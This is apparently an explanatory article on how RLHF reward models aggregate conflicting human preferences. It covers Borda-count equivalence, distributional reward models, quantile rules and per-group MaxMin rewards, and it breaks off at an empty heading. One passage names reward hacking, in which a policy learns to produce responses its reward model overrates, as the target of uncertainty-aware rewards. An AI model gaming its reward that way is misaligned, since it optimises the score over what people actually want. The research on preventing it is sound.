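# Distributional and personalized reward models as alternatives to a single aggregate target

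## How preference training turns many people's choices into one score

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human opinion. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and collect many thousands of these choices. They use the choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores responses to predict which one people will prefer. Then they train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The usual reward model gives each response a single number, which loses little information when people agree about what a good response looks like. When people disagree, the number depends on how much weight each side gets, and the developers may never have chosen that weighting deliberately.

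Several research groups have proposed reward models that preserve disagreement between people. Some give each response a range of scores. Others fit a separate reward for each user or group, or a weighted set of rewards that together reproduce how a population splits. But a chatbot still has to send some response, and some outputs, such as a statement on behalf of a group or a default answer that millions of people see, reach people who would have chosen differently. It is therefore an open question whether these proposals avoid committing to an aggregate target, meaning a single ranking, score or policy that settles how conflicting preferences combine, or only delay that commitment. Answering it requires a fairly exact understanding of how the ordinary method handles disagreement.

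### From comparisons to a trained model

The ordinary method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose origins Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Its raw material comes from annotators, the people who compare responses and say which is better. To turn their choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

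$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to some fixed prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

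Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they passed over. A comparison that the model already gets right by a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss. One that it gets wrong by the same gap adds about 3.05.

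Next comes the chatbot itself, which this literature treats as a policy: a probability for each possible response to a prompt. In the standard formulation, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, lay out in a survey of the field, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

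The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The other term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, using the KL divergence to measure how far its probabilities have moved. A larger $\beta$ weakens this penalty. If nothing else constrains the policy, the optimum has an exact form, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$. Training to this optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential in its reward, so at large $\beta$ a small gap in score becomes a large gap in how often people see each response.

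Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a technique called direct preference optimization. The problem of disagreement remains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the technique replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one without adding a theory of whose preferences count.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

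In the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, with no term for the person judging. If two annotators reliably disagree, the model can only treat their disagreement as random noise around a shared reward.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company's chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers for feedback, including whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. Their answers depend on their income, which the reward model doesn't receive. If 80% of the customers are well off, most of the feedback favors other content, and RLHF trains the chatbot to mention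 the grant less. The well-off majority gains slightly because it no longer has to skip a paragraph, while the poorer students lose advice on how to pay for college.

The annotator's identity is the most obvious kind of hidden context, but there are others. In one Anthropic dataset, some comparisons record which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. A single reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no input showing which instruction the annotator was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count ordinary lapses of judgment as hidden context, since they vary in ways the model's input doesn't capture.

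Fitting one reward to such data still produces a definite ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry reward fitted in RLHF ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over annotators and over the responses it is compared with.

The proof is short. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and suppose every pair comes up equally often. At the minimum of the loss, nudging any single reward $r(y)$ up or down brings no improvement, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero:

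$$\sum_{z} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big] = 0$$

The win rate that the model predicts for $y$, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual average win rate of $y$, which is its Borda count. Let $f(t)$ be the predicted average win rate of a response with reward $t$, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The function $f$ is the same for every response and always rises with $t$. Since the Borda count of $y$ equals $f(r(y))$, ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank tournament players.

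The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models are neural networks whose parameters tie all the scores together, which can make the ranking worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the response. Even when every annotator prefers one response to another, the fitted reward can rank the other higher, which no standard voting rule would do. The Borda ranking therefore describes how RLHF handles disagreement in the ideal case.

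Borda count favors responses that do fairly well against everything, sometimes over a response that most people would pick. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but its Borda count is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, because B wins every comparison with C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that RLHF inherits, since the rule can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. If C is removed, A wins, so the order of A and B depends on which other responses the developers happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues note that this is especially awkward with language models, because they generate many near-copies of the same answer and each copy counts as another opponent.

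Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In this case, if A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A comes out ahead.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model because they regard minority labels as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A has won two contests and B one, so this data cleaning step changes the winner to A.

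### Two readings of a split vote

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the labels are supposed to show. Suppose there is one right answer, as when two responses give different doses of a medicine. Then each label is evidence about it. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, treats voting this way: a correct outcome exists, each vote is a noisy perception of it, and a voting rule is a best guess at the truth given the votes. (Only some of the common rules turn out to be a best guess under any noise model.)

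On this reading, a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 justifies overruling the minority. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy passes 80% at 17 voters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*. With 101 annotators of the same accuracy, it is about 98%.

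The assumption that annotators judge independently is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* stresses that people who never influence each other can still err together, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Annotators who all follow the same guidelines, or who are all swayed by a confident tone, can make the same mistakes, so the 101st annotator adds much less than the formula suggests.

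If the labels only show what people favor, such as a long answer over a short one, a 60–40 split describes the pool of annotators and is not a noisy measurement of something else. More labels make the description more precise. With 101 annotators, the 60% is accurate to within about ten percentage points, and with 10,000 it is accurate to within one. But no amount of data determines how to combine the two sides. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a majority label can be defensible where annotators supply evidence about a fact, but that developers should keep the shares where annotators supply evidence about a community's preferences, because the shares are what developers set out to measure.

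A split among annotators can come from error or from differences in taste, and the split alone doesn't show which. If 101 annotators are each right 60% of the time, the typical result is about 61 against 40, which looks like a difference in taste. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes the same point about panels of AI advisers. As a panel of independent, competent advisers grows, visible dissent becomes nearly inevitable, and if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority.

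Telling noise from signal requires looking at what people disagree about. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in two datasets. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs, people preferred different responses in 39% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone was tied or had only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair, the figure was 24%. When the researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played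 a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

These percentages come from small hand-labeled samples, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. Some of the disagreements also don't reflect deep conflicts. About a fifth involved a prompt that could be read two ways, and a clarifying question might have resolved them. Still, the results make it hard to defend treating disagreement as noise by default.

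Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary reward models on the two datasets. The models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when training used every individual label and not just the majority's. This is worse than expected from the theorem, since an even split should pull the two rewards together if scores can adjust freely. Even a perfect fit would be ambiguous, because two nearly equal scores can mean that nobody minds which response they get, or that half the population strongly prefers one and half the other.

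Coyne describes another arrangement, in which annotators extend the designers' judgment rather than provide evidence or answer a poll, and finds it in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they gave a soft rejection to annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Because a loss function can only aggregate the choices of annotators who remain in the pool, the researchers had decided part of the weighting before they fitted a model. In a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

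Coyne also considers giving annotators real authority, as a kind of small legislature drawn from the public. A majority vote might then bind the developers, but the justification would be fairness, which needs a separate argument.

### Three responses and five rules

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, X, Y and Z. Three quarters of the population value them at 7, 6 and 5, and the remaining quarter value them at 0, 6 and 10. Everyone always picks the response they value more.

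| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the majority (75%) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Reward for the minority (25%) | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Borda count against the other two | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | 5.25 | 6.00 | 6.25 |
| Lowest reward in either group | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Borda count picks X, which wins 75% of its comparisons with each rival. The average rule, which chooses the output with the highest reward averaged over people, picks Z. The minority's 10 is enough to outweigh the majority's mild preference the other way. The max-min rule chooses the output whose lowest reward for any group or person is as high as possible, and it picks Y, which gives both groups 6. (No random mixture of the three responses would guarantee both groups more than that.)

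Random dictatorship picks a person at random and returns the output that person would choose, so it returns X 75% of the time and Z 25% of the time. It never returns Y, although both groups find Y tolerable. The expected reward is 6.5 for the majority and 2.5 for the minority. If the system can give different people different outputs, the majority can get X and the minority Z, so everyone gets their favorite. This works only when one person's output doesn't matter to anyone else.

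Ordinary RLHF follows the Borda rule. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to these choices, with Y's score fixed at zero, gives X a score of about 0.76 and Z about −0.76. The fitted model predicts that X beats Y 68% of the time and Z 82% of the time. The true figure is 75% in each case, so both predictions are wrong, but their average is correct, as the first-order condition requires. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, training with $\beta = 1$ produces X 59% of the time, Y 28% and Z 13%. With $\beta = 5$ it produces X about 98% of the time and Z almost never, although a quarter of the population wanted Z.

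Developers also can't see the rewards in the top two rows of the table. If the minority's reward for Z were 7 instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same, but the average for Z would drop to 5.5 and the average rule would switch to Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that works from such comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average reward, however much data it has. Random dictatorship needs only each person's favorite, whereas the average rule needs to know how strongly people feel and also needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that a reward of a given size means as much for one person as for another.

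A reward model that kept both groups' rows intact would represent this population far better than the scores 0.76, 0 and −0.76 do, but it would not determine whether to choose X, Y, Z, a lottery or a split delivery. We should therefore ask of any such method what it represents about people's preferences, which rule then picks the output, and who sets that rule.

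## A range of scores for each response

A reward model can preserve some of the disagreement among annotators by giving each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this method, distributional preference learning (DPL), in the same paper as their Borda theorem, and much of the later work on distributional reward models builds on it. For response X in the three-response example, a perfect DPL model would output a score of 7 with probability 0.75 and a score of 0 with probability 0.25. The model estimates how much the score would vary across annotators or any other hidden context, but it doesn't identify who is judging.

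### Two ways to describe the spread

In the mean-and-variance version, a neural network outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ for each response, and the score follows a bell curve with that mean and spread. If an annotator chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y^+) - \mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y^+)^2 + \sigma(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Suppose the means differ by 2. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that the better response wins 92% of the time, and if both are 3, it predicts 68%. So the model can fit a split vote either by moving the means together or by widening the spreads. A single pair doesn't show which is right, but other pairs can. A response that 68% of people love and 32% hate will lose about a third of its comparisons even against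 poor responses, and only a wide spread fits that pattern.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on paired comparisons.

The categorical version fixes $n$ evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ (ten of them in the experiments) and outputs a probability $p(u_i \mid y)$ for each. Its loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(u_i \mid y^+)\, p(u_j \mid y^-)\, w_{ij}$$

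where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. A categorical distribution can have two peaks, so it can represent the scores for X, which a bell curve can only blur into one hump.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure of how much hidden context matters across a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

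The numerator is the variation between the responses' average scores, and the other term in the denominator is the average variation within each response's distribution. If everyone agrees, $r^2$ is 1. For X, Y and Z it is about 0.04, because the three averages are close together and nearly all the variation comes from which group is judging.

This variation differs from uncertainty due to limited data. After a million comparisons, a model should estimate X's distribution very precisely, but that distribution should still be split 75 to 25. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, describes mean-and-variance models, including DPL, as capturing variation in the labels themselves. It treats ensembles of reward models and Bayesian methods as estimating the uncertainty that comes from what a model hasn't yet learned, which more data should reduce.

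### A dataset with a hidden instruction

The main experiment used the Anthropic dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt often revealed which instruction the annotators had followed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the other instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model. Because the hidden context was an instruction that the researchers had concealed, the experiment didn't test whether DPL can recover differences between people.

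Both versions of DPL detected the mixing, which lowered their $r^2$. The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained only on helpfulness labels, 0.77 when trained only on harmlessness labels and 0.53 when trained on both. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An $r^2$ is informative only when compared with values from the same kind of model, since the mean-and-variance model scored 0.53 on mixed data and the categorical model scored the same on harmlessness labels alone.

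The researchers also tested the models on 187 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. Separately, they measured how often each model agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary requests.

| Training labels | Reward model | Score used | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
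| Helpfulness only | Standard | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean-and-variance | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the researchers ranked responses by mean score, both DPL models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement appeared when they ranked responses by the 0.01 quantile, the level that a response's score falls below only 1% of the time. The two rows for each DPL model describe the same trained network, so the gain came from the ranking rule. That rule requires a distribution, since a single score has no lower quantile.

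The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. With the quantile rule, the mean-and-variance model rated the harmful response higher in 38 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and a difference of nine pairs could be due to chance. The categorical model's drop from 60 to 25 is much less likely to be due to chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of responses. The harmful one has the higher mean score but also the wider spread, because the helpfulness labels favor it and the harmlessness labels count against it. Its lower quantile therefore falls below that of the safe response. The rule penalizes any response with a long lower tail, whether or not it is harmful, so it could also penalize a safe answer that some annotators find useless.

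### What a quantile decides

With the true distributions for X, Y and Z, each response wins under some quantile.

| Score used | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 quantile | 0 | 6 | 5 | Y |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 5 | X |
| 0.9 quantile | 7 | 6 | 10 | Z |
| Mean | 5.25 | 6 | 6.25 | Z |

Any quantile below 0.25 selects Y, any quantile between 0.25 and 0.75 selects X, and any higher quantile selects Z. Choosing a quantile therefore means choosing whose dissatisfaction counts. At 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the population can give a response a low score by strongly disliking it, but a group of 0.5% can't. At the median, a quarter of the population can value a response at nothing without affecting its score. The comparisons give no reason to prefer one quantile over another, and in this experiment the researchers chose it.

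The quantile rule also requires comparing rewards between people, since it treats the minority's 0 for X as worse than the majority's 5 for Z. But it requires a weaker comparison than the average rule does, because stretching or squeezing parts of the reward scale in the same way for everyone can change which response has the highest average but not which has the highest quantile.

The assumed shape of the distribution also matters. X has the highest true median, but a mean-and-variance model would select Z under the median rule even if it had the correct mean and spread for each response, because a bell curve's median equals its mean.

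### Scores without owners

Both DPL losses treat the scores of the two responses as independent draws. In the example, that amounts to asking one random person about X and a different random person about Z. X scores higher only if the first person values it at 7 and the second values Z at 5, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The actual share of people who prefer X is 75%, because everyone who values X at 7 also values Z at 5.

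This affects training as well as prediction. The loss penalizes the true distributions because they predict 56% where the data show 75%. Other distributions fit all three pairs exactly. In one, everyone gives X a 6, Y gets 7 with probability 0.25 and 5 otherwise, and Z gets 10 with probability 0.25 and 4 otherwise. X then looks uncontroversial, and the 0.01 quantile selects it, although a quarter of the real population values X at 0. In another, X gets 10 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, everyone gives Y a 6, and Z gets 7 with probability 0.25 and 5 otherwise, so the 0.01 quantile selects Y. Both fits have the same loss. Comparisons with more responses would rule out some of the exact fits, but a low quantile protects the minority only if training happens to assign the low scores to the right responses.

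Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call the information that DPL lacks "persistent annotator identity". In a table with a row of rewards for each group and a column for each response, DPL estimates the values in each column but not which values belong to the same row. If two outputs each get a score of 0 from a quarter of the population, DPL can't show whether it is the same quarter both times. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore learn a set of complete reward functions, which can reveal that one sequence of actions burdens a single group while another spreads the burden across groups. They accept that the risk of a single chatbot response depends only on that response's own distribution. That holds if the distribution is correct, but the example shows that ignoring identity can also distort the estimate.

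Fang and colleagues prove a related result for the mean-and-variance version. The predicted choices stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change affects the ranking of responses to a single prompt, by mean or by quantile. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so both numbers can differ between prompts. We therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether people disagree more about one prompt than another, and the comparisons don't determine $r^2$, which pools all prompts.

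Their remedy is to collect two extra labels per response, recording whether its quality clears a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of clearing them, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

so the two labels determine both the mean and the spread. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark rose from 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model to 82.1%.

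However, the extra labels in these experiments, which were meant to fix the scale of human disagreement, came from another reward model or a language model acting as a judge, not from people. Fang and colleagues also found that selecting responses by lower quantiles gave better results, but they measured quality with a single "gold" reward model. This shows that cautious scoring agrees better with one aggregate scorer, but leaves open whether it serves a divided population better.

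### Detecting divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues use distributions more modestly, to flag pairs that divide people so that developers can remove them or treat them separately. They sort the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: unclear prompts, response style, refusals and errors. Besides length, style includes formatting and taste in creative writing. Formatting played a part in 20% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 32% of those in HelpSteer2, and taste in creative writing played a part in 14% and 22%. Another 20% of the MultiPref cases involved two refusals that turned the user down in different ways. A wide spread of scores can therefore reflect disagreement about formatting as easily as disagreement about safety, and scoring responses by a low quantile penalizes both.

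The researchers changed DPL's training in two ways. First, they used every annotator's full label, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. Second, they dropped the assumption of independence, which changes the variance of the difference between two scores to

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

They set the correlation $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. This captures people's tendency to score similar responses alike. Because $\rho$ is never negative, it can't capture opposed tastes like those in the three-response example, where the people who like X most like Z least.

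They tested how well each model predicted individual annotators' choices and identified divisive pairs. The detection score is the probability that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random non-divisive pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
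| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Original mean-and-variance DPL | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five-category classifier | – | 65.9% | – | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models detected divisive pairs slightly worse than guessing. The original DPL loss did somewhat better but reduced accuracy a lot, which it hadn't done in the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness. The revised model recovered the accuracy, but it changed both the labels and the correlation, so the results don't show which change mattered more. Even the best detector, a classifier that predicts the distribution of annotators' ratings on a five-point scale, would often miss a divisive pair.

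The classifier was still good enough to find problems in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbots' answers. Of the 50 prompts it rated most divisive, 21 led some chatbots to comply and others to refuse, and the automated grader rated compliance above refusal every time. Used this way, a distribution identifies where people disagree, but someone else still has to choose the output.

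### Disagreement treated as doubt

Later reward models can describe more complicated splits, but they still reduce the distribution to a single number to rank responses. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bell curve, which has only one peak, with a distribution that can take any shape. The model refines random noise step by step into a score, and repeats this 32 times to build up the distribution. Wang, He and colleagues compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and found that they tracked disagreement. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other.

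Wang and colleagues choose an output by its mean score or by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. The second rule improved accuracy on their benchmarks by at most 0.38 percentage points. Several of those benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, where a wide spread is a sign that the model may be wrong. When a population really disagrees, the spread represents that disagreement, but the rule still treats it as doubt and so favors responses that nobody strongly dislikes. With the true means and spreads in the three-response example, the rule selects Y, as it would with any multiplier above about 0.12.

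In *PRISM*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) give each response a weighted mixture of bell curves, one from each of eight small scoring heads on top of a frozen language model. A router sets the weights based on the prompt. Different heads are supposed to capture conflicting preferences, and the width of each curve is supposed to capture uncertainty. Some heads came to specialize in qualities like humor and storytelling, and others in rigor and factual accuracy.

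The model does not cleanly separate uncertainty from disagreement. According to the researchers' derivation, training widens a head's curve when the labels conflict, so the width reflects disagreement as well as uncertainty. The widths were also about 25% larger on unfamiliar test data, as a measure of uncertainty should be. The loss samples a head separately for each response, so it can compare one response's humor score with the other's accuracy score. This is a new form of DPL's independence problem.

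For policy training, Zhou and colleagues convert the mixture into the probability that a response beats a baseline response, which they acknowledge compresses the distribution into one number. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 4.05 after training with an ordinary reward model, 6.15 with a weighted average of the heads' means and 6.55 with the full mixture. For a smaller Qwen model, the scores were 19.1, 19.2 and 20.2. The extra information helped in both cases, but the router had already set the weight of each criterion.

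Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, model only uncertainty. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Their starting point is a distribution $p(r)$ over the possible rewards of a response, for example from an ensemble of reward models. They imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, but who pays a penalty for moving away from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

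$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

(A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty here. Hahami and colleagues also put $\beta$ in front of the KL penalty in policy training, so their $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the earlier formula.) To solve this, let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. The quantity in braces then equals

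$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the adversary does best with $Q = Q^*$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The effective reward approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary has to stay close to $p$, and approaches the lowest reward that $p$ allows as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. If $p$ is a normal distribution, the effective reward is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues use these results to show that three existing rules for ensembles (take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance) are special cases of one formula.

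The formula works equally well if $p$ describes people, but caution then has a different effect. If two reward models in an ensemble of ten give a response a low score, the response may have a flaw that affects everyone, and caution protects every user. Caution instead gives two people priority over the other eight when those two value the response at 0, since there is no hidden flaw to discover. More data would shrink the penalty for disagreement among models, but not for disagreement among people.

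In the three-response example, Y has the highest effective reward when $\beta$ is below about 8.4, and Z has the highest when $\beta$ is above that. X, the favorite of three quarters of the population, never has the highest because its effective reward can't exceed its mean of 5.25. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight that keeps the policy close to its starting model. If a developer applied this default to a distribution over people, the weight meant to limit drift during training would also determine how much the worst-off group counts.

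## A reward for each group and a policy for the worst-off

A developer who records which annotator made each comparison can fit a shared reward model to annotators who choose alike. This recovers whole rows of the reward table, not only the values in each column. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent proposal of this kind. It fits a mixture of reward models, one for each group, and then trains a single policy by the max-min rule.

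### Sorting annotators into groups

Nobody needs to know in advance who belongs to which group. The developers choose the number of groups, start with that many reward models, and alternate between two steps:

1. They assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that annotator's choices taken together.
2. They refit each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

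They repeat the steps until the groups stop changing. In symbols, annotator $h$ goes to group

$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \sigma\big(r_u(y^+) - r_u(y^-)\big)$$

where the product runs over that annotator's comparisons. Suppose an annotator has made three choices. One model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.336 and 0.14, so the annotator joins the first model's group, although the second model predicted one of the choices better.

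This procedure is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard technique for fitting models with hidden categories. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a softer version that divides each annotator among the groups according to how well each group's model fits the annotator's choices. If the two groups were equally large, the annotator above would count 71% toward one and 29% toward the other.

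Both versions need data that can identify the groups. Suppose each person compares X with Z once, and 75% pick X. The population could contain two groups with fixed and opposite tastes, or a single group whose members would each pick X 75% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are linear in known features, one binary choice per person isn't enough to identify the hidden groups, however many people take part, but one choice among three responses is.

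### What one reward costs a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the extra models with a lower bound on how far a single reward must be from what a distinctive group wants. In the simplest case, with two groups, the pooled probability of choosing one response over another is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by size. It therefore differs from one group's own probability by the other group's share times the difference between the two groups' probabilities. In the three-response example, nobody in the minority picks X over Z, but the pooled figure is 75%, which is off by 75 percentage points for the minority and 25 for the majority.

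For any number of groups, the bound is

$$\|\phi - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi$ holds the parameters of the single reward, $\phi_u$ those of group $u$'s own reward, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, and $D$ caps the size of the features that the reward depends on. The distinctiveness $\epsilon$ measures how much farther group $u$'s choice probabilities lie from those of some reference group than any other group's do. Distinctiveness matters more than size in this formula, because the factor $1 - \eta_u$ only rises from 0.5 to 0.99 when a group shrinks from half of the data to 1%.

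The proof assumes that a single reward can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model it often can't, as in the three-response example.

Chakraborty and colleagues then use this to derive a lower bound on the "alignment gap", which is how much reward a group loses when it gets the shared policy instead of one trained for it alone. Reward here is counted after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their published bound is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, but the proof squares the distance between the parameters, so the factor should be $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller. The guaranteed loss is still larger for groups that are small or unusual.

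They call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF, but it doesn't show that using several rewards would close the gap. The gap is measured against a policy made for one group, and when groups want different things, every shared policy does worse than that for at least one group. If the policy always returns Y, the majority gets one point less than it would from its favorite, and the minority gets four points less.

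### Training for whoever is lowest

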